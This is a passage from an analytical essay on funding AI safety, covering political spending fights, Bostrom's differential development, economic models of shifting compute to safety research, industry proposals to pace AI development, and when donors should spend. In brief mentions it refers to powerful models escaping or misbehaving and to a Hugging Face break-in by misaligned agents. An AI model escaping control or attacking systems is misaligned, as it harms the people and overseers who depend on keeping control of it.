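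Some object that a divided movement would be too weak. They argue that Democrats will lead on technology regulation and need labour unions and child safety groups to do it, so donors should back the one coalition that can win. Leicht answers that each message eventually wins over a presidential candidate and a few lawmakers, and that more money after that mostly pays for expensive election fights.

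The harder objection is that holding back, even for a year, leaves the industry unopposed. Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target, and *Consider supporting Alex Bores* told donors that the aim was to show politicians what happens to anyone who stands up to AI companies. If nobody had defended him, Leading the Future could have made that point without spending much. Leicht reports that operatives defend the spending on these grounds, and he accepts that somebody will spend money on AI politics whatever safety donors do. His advice is about where to spend, so it conflicts with this objection only when a donor must choose between funding a fight today and funding an organisation that will be ready next year.

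Events since he wrote suggest that backlash is real, but so far it has mostly hurt the industry. Public First had hoped to raise $50 million but had $80 million by the end of June, and its organisers credited anger at the industry's spending, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). After the Bores race, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million. Leading the Future's only named Democratic donor said he would not give again. Some people at Meta now wonder whether its campaign for influence in Washington did more harm than good, as Hindustan Times' *She Brought Meta and Trump Together* reports.

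This could reassure safety donors, since voters are closer to their position than to the industry's. But Brockman's employees were reacting to how the money was used, and safety money is open to criticism on that point too. Public First's nonprofit arm doesn't have to name its donors, while Leading the Future's main super PAC does. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* argues that this is awkward for a movement that demands transparency from AI companies. Undisclosed donors also limit Leicht's remedy of diversification. Public First already has separate committees for Republicans and Democrats, and opponents treat them as one. A dozen new groups with undisclosed donors would look even more like a coordinated campaign, so diversification probably requires donors who are willing to be named.

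## Changing the speed and direction of AI development

Some of the laws that advocates want would slow AI development or make companies use their computers differently. Companies could also agree among themselves to do either. A donor who funds AI research in general speeds up development slightly.

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed *differential technological development*, the principle that people should slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against dangers from nature or other technologies. He thought people probably couldn't hold back a commercially valuable technology forever, but that they could still influence the order in which technologies arrive. For example, a vaccine against an engineered virus is worth much more if it exists before the virus does. For AI, the principle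 favours having safety methods ready before the systems that need them, either by delaying the systems or by developing the methods sooner.

### Risk per month and risk per step

Bostrom later distinguished two kinds of risk that respond differently to delay. *State risk* builds up for as long as a dangerous situation lasts. For example, the longer a company runs a powerful model, the more chances the model has to escape or misbehave. *Step risk* comes from a particular change, such as training a stronger model whose behaviour nobody can predict. It depends on how far capability advances and is about the same whether the advance takes a month or a year.

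Suppose, with invented numbers, that running a company's current models carries a state risk of 1% a month, and that moving to the next level takes ten months and carries a step risk of 20%. The total risk is 10% + 20% = 30%. If the company first waits ten months and learns nothing, the total rises to 40%, because the wait adds 10% of state risk and the step is as dangerous as before. If safety research during the wait halves the 30% risk that follows, the total is 10% + 15% = 25%. Waiting lowers the total risk only if the research removes more than a third of the later risk.

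These figures are *hazards*, which can be added up over time. Adding probabilities isn't quite right, because a catastrophe that ends human control can happen only once. A total hazard *H* gives a probability of 1 − exp(−*H*), so hazards of 30%, 40% and 25% mean probabilities of about 26%, 33% and 22%.

The argument for delay is therefore about what people learn in the extra time. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* adds that automating safety research doesn't remove the need for time. AI systems may do most of the work faster than people could, but they still have to finish it at each stage before a company builds the next, more dangerous system. Delay could also help even if people learn nothing new, if rushing makes each step more dangerous, for example because a company skips tests.

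### Safety research at the customers' expense

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, quantifies these effects in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). Gan models one company's progress from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at almost all mental work. At full speed, this takes 18 months. The company's computing power, or *compute*, doubles every six months. Half of it goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers.

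Capability advances slowly at first and then very fast, because better models speed up the research that produces their successors. The company needs about 15 months to get halfway and three more to finish. Meanwhile, it accumulates safety knowledge. When safety research gets its usual 5% of compute, a month of it reduces all later hazard by 8.3%. Doubling that compute speeds up learning by only a fifth, because half of the learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half has diminishing returns.

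The danger in any month is then

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed) × exp(−safety knowledge)

At full speed, the hazards add up to a 75% chance of catastrophe, defined here as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Half of the total hazard is state risk and half is step risk, and three quarters of it falls in the last three months.

Gan then lets a regulator move compute from customers to safety research. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have had over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. Capability research keeps its half of the compute, so every new model arrives on its original date. If the split stays constant, the regulator can raise the safety share to 14.8% within this limit, which lowers the risk from 75% to 58%. Doing the safety work early lowers it to 51%. The best schedule Gan found starts with more than a third of all compute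 in safety research and returns to 5% once capability is halfway. Starting early helps because safety knowledge reduces risk from then on, and customers lose little at the start, when the company has less compute and its models are weaker.

If the risk at full speed is 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. But Gan adjusts the other inputs so that safety research is about equally productive in both cases, and in both it removes nearly half of the hazard. The second result therefore doesn't independently support the first.

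A fall of 11 percentage points is 55 times the 20 basis points assumed for the Great American AI Act in the campaign example. A campaign that made a rule like Gan's even one percentage point more likely would be worth 11 basis points. These figures depend on assumptions, most importantly that safety research works well.

That assumption comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals by a group that forecasts AI development. For the sake of example, it supposes a 75% risk at full speed and guesses that strict regulation could bring this down to about 40%. Gan represents the regulation as a year's pause at the start and chooses the productivity of safety research that makes the pause produce the 40%:

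0.018 + 0.356 × 1.386 = 0.511, or a probability of 40%

At full speed, the total hazard is 1.386. A year of safety research multiplies it by 0.356, while waiting adds only 0.018 because the first model in the scenario isn't very dangerous. If nobody had learned anything during the pause, the risk would have risen slightly, to 75.7%. The fall from 75% to 51% is therefore largely a guess about regulation expressed as a claim about compute, and someone who doubts the guess has no reason to accept the result. The finding that safety work should come early is more robust, because it depends mainly on knowledge staying useful as models improve.

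### When to cut capability research

The regulator could also take the compute from capability research. Each percentage point taken this way delays the end of the 18 months by about three days. It also removes 25% more hazard than a point taken from customers, because safety knowledge has more time to grow before each new model arrives. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the compute that the company will free up when it no longer needs capability research.

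Which source of safety compute sacrifices less depends largely on what happens to those freed chips. If they can serve customers immediately, finishing the AI is worth a lot to customers, so taking the safety compute from customers now sacrifices less. If the chips suit only training, finishing is worth less, and taking the compute from capability research sacrifices less. The two options are equal when customers get 63.5% of the company's compute once the AI is finished.

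Capability research is also the better place to take compute from if it already uses most of the compute, because losing one percentage point then slows it less. With the other inputs unchanged, this holds when research uses more than 64% of compute, whatever happens to the chips. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. On that figure, the company should cut capability research first, but the 73% also includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be lower.

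At the 11.5% budget, allowing cuts to capability research as well lowers the risk by less than a percentage point compared with the best schedule that takes only from customers. The difference is much larger if society is willing to give up more. With a budget six times as large, taking all of it from customers leaves a 30% risk, and cutting capability research too lowers this to 21%, even if customers can use all the chips this frees.

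### Rival companies and rival countries

The first model has only one company, which obeys the regulator. In three companion papers, Gan uses the same assumptions about technology to study stricter promises, competing companies and competing countries. The table shows some of the results.

| Who acts, and how | Risk before | Risk after | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company does safety work early | 75% | 51% | Capability research stays at half of compute |
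| One company does only safety research for a year, then resumes | 75% | 8% | Customers get nothing for 30 months |
| Three companies obey a common limit on research | 75% | 6% | No foreign rival; the process takes 69 months |
| One of the three slows down alone | 75% | 57% | The other two slow down a little |
| Two countries both pause for two years | 80% | 7% | The first to finish ends the danger for both |
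| The leading country alone sets minimum shares for customers and safety | 80% | 41% | Same |
| The leading country alone caps monthly risk | 80% | 97% | Same |

The year of pure safety research comes from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), which examines whether a regulator can promise both a cap on monthly hazard and a delay of no more than a year. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so research must halve the hazard nearly six times. With all compute in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the total is about 17 months. The regulator has 30 months, the usual 18 plus the year of delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, even spending all 30 months on it would not be enough, and the regulator could not keep both promises under any rule.

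The plan in the table still works if productivity is only 69% of what was assumed. The company's compute quadruples during the year of safety research, so afterwards it can repeat its normal development path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety. Few companies would survive 30 months without customers, so the 8% is better read as a technical limit than as the result of a policy anybody will adopt.

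Competition makes even modest restraint difficult. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies competing for a commercial prize. Each company counts only a third of the hazard its own speed creates, because the other two bear the rest, but it gets the full benefit of arriving early. A racing company accepts another month of delay only if that month removes at least 8.3 percentage points of hazard. Companies deciding together would accept the delay for a quarter of a point, and would almost stop capability research.

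A company that slows down alone reduces the risk by only 27% as much as the same limit would if it applied to all three. Requirements to do more safety work also lose part of their effect, because safer models make racing less dangerous and the companies speed up. If all three must put 25% of their compute into safety, they raise capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only to 54%. If a common limit also applied to capability research, the risk would be 4%. The fall to 51% in the first model likewise depends on somebody holding capability research at half of compute. These results don't measure how much rivalry matters in reality, because Gan sets the strength of the competition at whatever level makes the companies choose 50%.

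Foreign rivals can make a safety measure dangerous. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader halts, the follower needs a year to catch up, because most of its progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes. The leader can therefore pause alone for up to a year, which lowers the global risk from 80% to 29%. A joint pause of the same length lowers it only slightly more, to 27%, but countries that pause together can continue for longer.

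All these figures assume that the first country to finish can end the danger for both, for instance by using its AI to defend against the other's. Almost all the benefit of a two-year joint pause depends on this assumption. If the second country carries on until it finishes too, the pause leaves the risk at 79%.

The cap on monthly risk backfires because it slows the leader near the end, when models are most dangerous. The follower, which learns about safety half as fast, can then catch up and run models as powerful as the leader's for longer.

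An agreement to pause also gets harder to keep over time. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the longer a country waits to cheat, the faster it can catch up. In Gan's model, the trailing country would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but less than six after two years. Inspectors must therefore find violations sooner, which costs more, and after about 19 months inspections cost more than the agreement is worth to the countries. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement lasts nearly 32 months. If they cost twice as much, neither country signs. Gan chose the values for what the agreement is worth to each country without evidence, so the dates are only illustrations.

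Outside money could plausibly make monitoring cheaper. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) studies how governments could check that nobody is doing banned research, which limits on chips alone would not prevent. Its starting points are that researchers need compute to test ideas, few people can currently advance the frontier, and AI will probably automate much of their work. A technical body with staff from the countries that sign could do the checking. Research on verification costs little compared with what Gan's countries stand to gain from a longer agreement, but its value depends on governments wanting an agreement.

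### When standing still is dangerous

Gan's scenario leaves out the dangers of a world without advanced AI. A 2026 paper that Gan draws on, by the economist Philip Trammell and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, shows that faster progress can lower the total risk if stagnation isn't safe either. People already live with nuclear weapons and the possibility of engineered pandemics, and this state risk builds up every year. If new technology can end it, developing it sooner means fewer dangerous years. Going faster doesn't add step risk, as long as each step is equally dangerous at any speed.

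How much this weakens the case for delay depends on how dangerous AI is. Suppose the risk from everything else is 0.1% a year and that safe, advanced AI would end it. Delaying AI by a year then adds 0.1 percentage points of risk from other sources. If AI carries a 25% risk, the delay is worthwhile if it removes more than 1/250 of that risk. If AI carries a 1% risk, the delay has to remove more than a tenth of it. If AI carries only a 0.1% risk, even removing all of it would only offset the added risk. People who think AI is fairly safe therefore have a good reason to want it soon, apart from any profits or medical cures.

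In Gan's first model, slowing capability research also raises the risk if safety research is less than about 16% as productive as assumed, because the extra months of exposure add more risk than the research done in them removes. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat technology as a single thing that advances faster or slower, so their result is an argument against delay. It has little bearing on moving compute from customers to safety research, which needn't delay anything.

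Funding AI research in general speeds up AI development slightly. A billion dollars is about 0.14% of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to invest in 2026. In Gan's model of competing companies, one percentage point more compute for capability research brings the end forward by 0.11 months, so a billion dollars would bring it forward by about half a day. At Gan's rates, that raises the risk by roughly three basis points if it starts at 75% and two if it starts at 25%. Half a day less exposure to other risks offsets only about a hundredth of a basis point. On these inputs, funding AI research in general does slight harm, far less per dollar than the good safety spending does under Shulman's rule.

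The calculation counts all capital expenditure as AI compute and treats the grant as only chips, so it leaves out rare inventions like RLHF. The effect also depends heavily on what the grant is for. At the allocation where Gan compares the two sources, a point of compute added to safety research removes four times as much hazard as a point added to capability research creates. A broad research programme would therefore lower overall risk if at least a fifth of it went to safety, provided that safety research is as productive as Gan assumes.

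### The 2026 proposals to pace the frontier

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government, in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories' reason was that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

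A week later the AI Futures Project published four ways the United States could start on its own. The first is a temporary pause, during which companies use all their compute to serve customers. The second sets minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research. The third bars companies from using models less than nine months old for AI research. The fourth caps the existential risk each company may create, for example at 1% a month, and has outside assessors estimate that risk.

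The AI Futures Project thinks the risk cap would be best if the government could run it well. Companies could then move quickly when they had good evidence of safety, and would slow down most near the end, when extra time is most valuable. It concedes that 1% a month is an enormous risk. By comparison, the US aviation regulator allows a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight.

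Gan's paper on countries supports the cruder rule, minimum shares, at least while a foreign rival is still racing. Minimum shares spread the delay over the whole period and halve the global risk, while the cap raises it. Gan tested only one design of the cap, against a rival that doesn't try to slow down. Still, a country acting alone probably shouldn't save its delay for the end.

Minimum shares are hard to enforce because a company can call capability research "safety research", and much research is both. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the code and results from their safety compute. A company that used it for capability research would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But companies would keep their best methods out of the published work, which could make it less relevant to the systems that matter. The AI Futures Project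 suggests starting at about 5% and raising the share if the results look good.

It also claims that the government could require pacing today with hardly any preparation. A commenter replied to the AI Futures Project that no existing statute explicitly mentions compute allocation, large training runs or capability limits, and that agencies have only the powers Congress gives them. If so, even a temporary pause may require a new law.

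Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei made a similar case in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls on companies to improve their models more slowly, though he expects that progress "will still seem fast". By then, AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what misaligned agents could do. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as arguing that "even an extra year or two" of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. In Gan's model of three companies, a common limit that adds a year lowers the risk from 75% to 47%, so Amodei's claim holds if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes.

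Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would let in outside evaluators, as Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun to do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Only the first step has made any progress. Elon Musk endorsed the call for pacing, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities from the public would not affect models used inside a company, such as the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

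On the second step, Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Competitors who agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law. Gan points out that the companies signed a White House accord two weeks after the essay, but it sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, a voluntary limit wouldn't last because each company would gain by breaking it. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed what Anthropic had done voluntarily in the meantime.

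In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that an unregulated race is likely to produce the worst outcomes but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei wrote, and a slowdown that preserves the current ranking benefits the leader. This is a good argument for having someone outside the industry write the rules, but it doesn't show that slower development would fail to reduce the risk.

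The Institute for Progress (IFP) would make pacing conditional. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to be dangerous, and at what level. If companies crossed that threshold, the government would give them incentives to shift compute and staff to applying existing AI or making automated research safer. This is closer to Bostrom's principle than a general slowdown is, and it does little harm if the danger never appears. Its weakness is that someone has to notice in time that the threshold has been reached, which requires the same access for outsiders as Amodei's first step.

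The third step went badly from the start. Alberto, a blogger, reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. Amodei had written in an earlier essay that he saw no way to persuade authoritarian countries to stop.

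He now wants any slowdown to come with tighter controls on chip exports to China and better protection against the theft and copying of American models. The AI Futures Project adds that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to copy. In Gan's model, halving the rate of copying lets the leading country pause for about 15 months instead of 12 and lowers the global risk from 29% to 18%.

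The same controls would help an agreement last by keeping China behind, but that also gives the Chinese government a reason not to sign one. Gan finds that a pause is easier to maintain when one side is clearly behind. If the follower is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and the two countries never reach an agreement at the assumed cost of monitoring.

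## Whether to spend now or later

A slowdown in AI development would give safety work more time. Without one, donors have to guess how many years remain and spread their money over them. Saved money can earn a return and pay for better-aimed work later, but it does nothing if powerful AI arrives before the donor spends it. Money spent now can also lead to more work later, for example by training someone who goes on to train others.

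### Direction first, research later

In 2014, the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Somebody who spent ten years making self-improving AI safer might discover that the main risk lay elsewhere, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the same problem anyway. Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

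Other kinds of work are more valuable when done early. If a field is heading the wrong way, changing course sooner wastes less effort. New skills and better management help in every remaining year. Recruitment compounds, and Ord thought an hour of it might produce a hundred hours of later work. He therefore recommended focusing more on direction, skills and growth for about a decade, and then more on research into the risks themselves. He allowed for some early research, for instance to find out whether a risk is real, to give the field academic standing, or to start a long chain of work where each result depends on the last.

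This advice assumed a long wait. In the survey Ord used, the median expert gave AI an even chance of reaching roughly human level by 2040. If recruits bring in others at 20% a year, one hour of recruiting becomes about 95 hours in 25 years, but only two and a half in five years. Ord's decade of preparation has also passed, so by his schedule effort should now be shifting towards direct work.

### Early AI against late AI

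Cotton-Barratt put numbers on a related choice in his 2015 report, which compares work for a world where AI comes early with work for a world where it comes late. Early means that roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years, so by 2035, and late means that it arrives in the 50 years after that. The comparison is a product of three ratios:

value of early work ÷ value of late work = (chance of early AI ÷ chance of late AI) × (aim of early work ÷ aim of late work) × (total effort on late AI ÷ total effort on early AI)

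"Aim" is how relevant today's work will turn out to be. The effort ratio has late AI in the numerator because, under logarithmic returns, extra work does less the more total effort a problem will receive. If AI comes late, people will have more time to work on the problem, and probably more money.

Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute gave their estimates, and the medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10:

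0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

They thought early AI was only about a fifth as likely as late AI, but an extra unit of work on early AI was worth about three times as much.

That calculation assumes that work today has no effect on how much others do later. In Cotton-Barratt's growth model, 1% more work so far means 1% more at every later date, and adding 1% is cheaper for the problem that has received less work. The median estimate was that late AI had received three times as much work as early AI, which gives:

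0.22 × 3 = 0.66

Late AI then comes out ahead, by about half. Cotton-Barratt thinks the truth lies somewhere between the two models.

The answer also depends on who makes the estimates. Five people estimated the ratio of total effort at between 1.4 and 30. With the other medians unchanged, anything below 3 reverses the first result. Estimates of the ratio of past work ran from 1 to 10, and anything above 4.5 reverses the second. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that neither kind of work is better by several factors of ten, and that people might be neglecting early AI. One reason he gave is that few people want to spend 20 years on something that will probably look like a waste of time afterwards.

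### The same calculation with today's forecasts

Cotton-Barratt's early period now has about nine years left, and forecasts have changed a lot. In his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord forecasts when AI will be powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were wrong. His median is 2038, with a 20% chance that it arrives within five years and a 10% chance that it takes more than a century. Interpolating linearly between these points gives a chance of about 37% by 2035 and 71% by 2085, so the chance that it arrives in the late period is about 34%. The ratio of the early period's probability to the late period's is then about 1.1.

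Ord also reproduces a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at nearly all mental work. Kokotajlo gives a 28% chance that this happens during the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% after that. This implies about a 70% chance by 2035 and a ratio of at least 2.3.

| Forecast | Early period ends | Ratio of probabilities | Direct model | Growth model |
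|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 2015 | 2035 | 0.22 | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| Ord, 2026 | 2035 | 1.1 | 16.5 | 3.3 |
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | 2035 | 2.3 | 35 | 6.9 |
| Ord, 2026 | 2031 | 0.4 | 6 | 1.2 |

With the 2035 cutoff, both models now favour early AI, but the table keeps the other medians from 2015, and the ratio of past work has almost certainly changed since then. Most safety research today studies current language models, which is mainly work on early AI. If early and late AI have now received equal amounts of work, the growth model with Ord's dates gives 1.1, which is nearly even. The model favours late AI once early AI has received more than 1.1 times as much work as late AI, or more than 2.3 times as much with Kokotajlo's dates.

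The last row moves the cutoff to 2031. Cotton-Barratt says his own cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, and a donor choosing between a project that would produce results in three years and one that would take eight might prefer the 2031 cutoff. With that cutoff and Ord's forecast, the growth model favours early AI only slightly.

Ord draws a similar conclusion without the formula. He thinks governments and universities do far too little to prepare for AI arriving soon, but that people who work on AI safety may have gone beyond hedging against early arrival and started betting on it. He notes that by 2035 there could be different leading companies, a different balance of power in chips, and a public that has stopped listening to warnings because what it was warned about didn't happen when expected. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he agreed that work that assumes AI will arrive soon is more concrete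 and more neglected, but still argued for a balanced portfolio.

### How much of the savings to spend each year

In 2022, Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built a model to find the best rate of spending. A single funder controls all the money for AI safety. Every year the funder decides how much to spend on research and how much on influence over AI companies and governments, and the rest earns a return:

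change in savings = return on savings − spending on research − spending on influence

Research and influence add up to preparedness, and the chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. The best plan is the one with the highest total, over all years, of

chance that AI arrives that year × chance of success with the preparedness reached by then × discount for other disasters

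The user has to supply about 40 inputs to the model. Cook and Corlouer guessed that the funder starts with $4 billion, which grows by 20% a year at first and 8.5% eventually. In their model, doubling a year's research budget produces 23% more new research. Research loses about 3% of its value each year as it goes out of date, whereas influence loses half its value in under three years because companies rise and fall. Influence also becomes more expensive as others compete for it.

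The table shows roughly what share of its savings the funder should spend each year, on average, from 2022 to 2030.

| Difficulty of making AI safe | Median date of AI 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer thought the field was spending at most 3% a year, which is lower than all these rates. The bottom row varies most because of the S-shaped curve. If the problem is hard and AI is far off, spending today's savings achieves little, so the funder does better to let them grow until they can pay for a serious attempt. If AI is close, the savings don't have time to grow.

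The gain from choosing the best spending rate is smaller than it might appear from the table. Compared with spending 4% a year forever, the best plan multiplies the chance of success by about 1.39 in the medium case with AI in 2030, but by less than 1.02 in the hard case with AI in 2050. When Cook varied nearly all the inputs at random, the best fixed rate was only 4% to 6% a year, though this test used few samples.

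Philip Trammell, the economist whose work on risk and growth Gan draws on, commented that the model was broadly on the right track for someone who controls the whole budget, but that its mistakes made the numbers unreliable. One mistake concerned spending after a "fire alarm", a late warning that powerful AI is about to arrive. The model raises research spending to the power 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it, so the results depend on the unit of money, which they shouldn't. With $100 million, early spending is about three times as productive as late spending if the money is counted in millions, and a hundred times as productive if it is counted in dollars. Cook replied that this mistake doesn't affect the main results because they leave out spending after the alarm, but he had not yet checked Trammell's other corrections.

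Trammell's other objection is that a donor who controls only part of the money, as almost every real donor does, has to predict how the others will respond. If a large funder plans to keep the field's total spending steady, a small donor who gives early may only cause the large funder to save more. Trammell modeled this interaction as a game and reached different conclusions.

A rough application to 2026 still suggests that funders should spend faster. Ord's median is 12 years away, which falls between the model's first two columns when those are counted in years from 2022. At medium difficulty, the best spending rate is then between 12% and 30% a year. The funders in Manifund's table expect to give $1.85 billion in 2026, which is 12% of about $15 billion or 30% of about $6 billion. Nobody knows how much money is waiting for AI safety. But according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises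 hopes for a charitable windfall*, Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, worth $112 billion at the initial public offering (IPO) price. If a seventh of that eventually goes to AI safety, that money alone will exceed $15 billion. Alexander Berger has said that Coefficient Giving wants to "spend faster" in response to the new wealth.

### Savings held in AI shares

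Cook and Corlouer assume that savings grow smoothly, but real savings can fall suddenly. They derived their $4 billion figure from an estimate that the effective altruism movement had $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried. His exchange, FTX, collapsed the following month. Some people who had left their jobs to start safety organisations with the new money then had to compete for grants from a much smaller pool.

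Much of the money expected for AI safety depends on Anthropic's share price. The company sold shares at $83 in November 2026. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports that the price fell to $73.85 on 25 November, then rose to a record $122.18 on 3 December. The founders' pledge was therefore worth about $100 billion at the low and $165 billion eight days later. The difference is 35 times what Manifund's funders expect to give to AI safety in the whole year, though the pledge is not limited to AI safety.

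Donors who hold shares in AI companies have an argument for keeping them and spending later. If AI advances quickly, the danger grows and the shares probably rise, so donors have the most money when they most need it. Investors sometimes call this *mission hedging*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $1 billion fund pays for all safety work. If it holds only AI shares, it is equally likely to double in a boom or lose 80% in a crash. If it is diversified, it stays at $1 billion either way. The AI shares have the higher expected value, $1.1 billion, but with logarithmic returns to safety spending, the boom adds one doubling of effort while the crash removes 2.3 doublings. Holding AI shares is better only if a doubling removes more than 2.3 times as much risk in the boom as in the crash. That could be true if the risk is, say, 25% when AI advances fast and 10% when it stalls.

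A small donor faces worse odds, because everyone else's money rises and falls with theirs. When the field's budget doubles, an extra dollar does half as much, and when the budget falls to a fifth, it does five times as much. An extra dollar therefore does ten times as much in the crash as in the boom if the risk is the same in both, and four times as much if the risk is 10% in the crash and 25% in the boom. Government money and past research would narrow this gap, since neither disappears when shares fall. Even so, a donor who owns no AI shares probably shouldn't buy them as a hedge, and could do more good by keeping some money ready for a crash.

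The hedge also fails if Anthropic loses value while AI keeps getting more dangerous. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* lists cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, among the main threats to the price. Competition from these models would shrink safety budgets without slowing AI down. Anthropic's price also doesn't always follow the rest of the industry. In late November, AI-related shares rallied after Nvidia reinstated its chief executive, but Anthropic's did not. Owning AI shares can also make it awkward for a funder to criticise the companies.

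Diversifying into other American shares would remove only part of the exposure. By the day Anthropic listed, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index had fallen more than 11% since early October, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), and broader indexes had fallen too. Protecting against an AI crash therefore requires holding some bonds or cash, which earn less if there is no crash.

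Most of Anthropic's shareholders can't sell yet. The German market report *Anthropic Aktie* gives the timetable. Staff other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their shares from the first day. Further batches can be sold from 15 December and in January and February 2027, and the largest batch by 17 May. Founders and big shareholders must wait up to a year. KSL says many employees also can't give away most of their shares before spring.

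Once employees can sell their shares, they can decide separately when to sell and when to spend. They can give shares to a *donor-advised fund*, an account that accepts the gift immediately and lets the donor choose the charities later. The fund can sell the shares and hold safer investments in the meantime. But nothing forces the donor to choose. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* warns that such accounts may limit the initial effect of the gifts.

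Anthropic's own charitable fund concentrates its exposure to the company instead of diversifying. According to UA.News, it holds 5% of Anthropic and may receive another two percentage points each time the valuation rises by more than half of its IPO level. The next threshold is $124.50 a share, just above the December record. In a boom, the fund's existing stake would be worth more and it could also receive a larger one, though its purpose is to spread the benefits of AI and its first commitment is $200 million to study AI's effect on workers.

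### Giving before the new money arrives

The forum post *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) proposes that donors who don't own AI shares respond to the expected inflow by giving more now. In its example, as Longterm Wiki summarises it, a donor with $200,000 to give over two years does more good by giving it all in the first year. Many organisations are short of money now, and those that grow early can make better use of large donations later.

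Logarithmic returns alone don't favour giving early. If what matters is total spending before powerful AI arrives, a dollar given in 2026 adds as much as a dollar given in 2028. Giving early has an advantage only if AI arrives before the new money does, or if early money makes later money more useful. The post's point about growth depends on the second condition, so it favours grants that help an organisation hire managers or test an idea over grants that pay for another year of routine work. *we need unhobbled donors* similarly argues that if huge funders will soon be able to expand whatever already works, today's donors should concentrate on starting things.

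Michael Dickens commented under the post on front-loading that donors had relied too much on FTX's money, and that young, fast-growing, unprofitable companies often fail. In December 2025 he guessed that Anthropic had a 30% chance of going public by the end of 2028, and it did so within a year. His warning still applies to groups that hire based on pledges, because the owners can't transfer most of the pledged shares for months, and nobody knows what the shares will be worth then.

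### Better information and cheaper research

The remaining reasons to wait are that donors will know more later and that AI will make research cheaper. Waiting to learn when AI will arrive is a poor plan, since Ord expects the timing to stay uncertain until events are upon us. It makes more sense to wait for evidence about which methods work, but somebody has to pay for the experiments that produce that evidence. Early results also provide protection for longer, as in Gan's model.

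The prospect of cheaper research is a stronger reason to wait. If the price of a given piece of research halves in a year, a dollar saved until then buys twice as much. Ord's forecast implies only about a 4% chance that transformative AI arrives within a given year, and Kokotajlo's implies about 11% for top-expert AI. Both chances are far too small to offset a halving of the price.

Research may be cheapest just when it is hardest to use. Cook and Corlouer guessed that after a "fire alarm", a warning that powerful AI is near, funders could spend only a tenth of their savings in the six months before it arrived, and that doubling their research budget would then yield only 3.5% more research. By that point, the useful work may need secret models that only a few people inside one company can use. In their model, the prospect of a warning raises the best rate of spending before it comes, though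 that part of the model contained the units mistake.

A donor can save the money meant for computing time and still spend now on what computing time can't replace, such as experienced people and agreements that let outsiders examine companies' models. Some slow projects remain worthwhile too. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a significant effect. After allowing for the chance that advanced AI arrives before then, the book keeps 80% of its value on his forecast and about half on Kokotajlo's.

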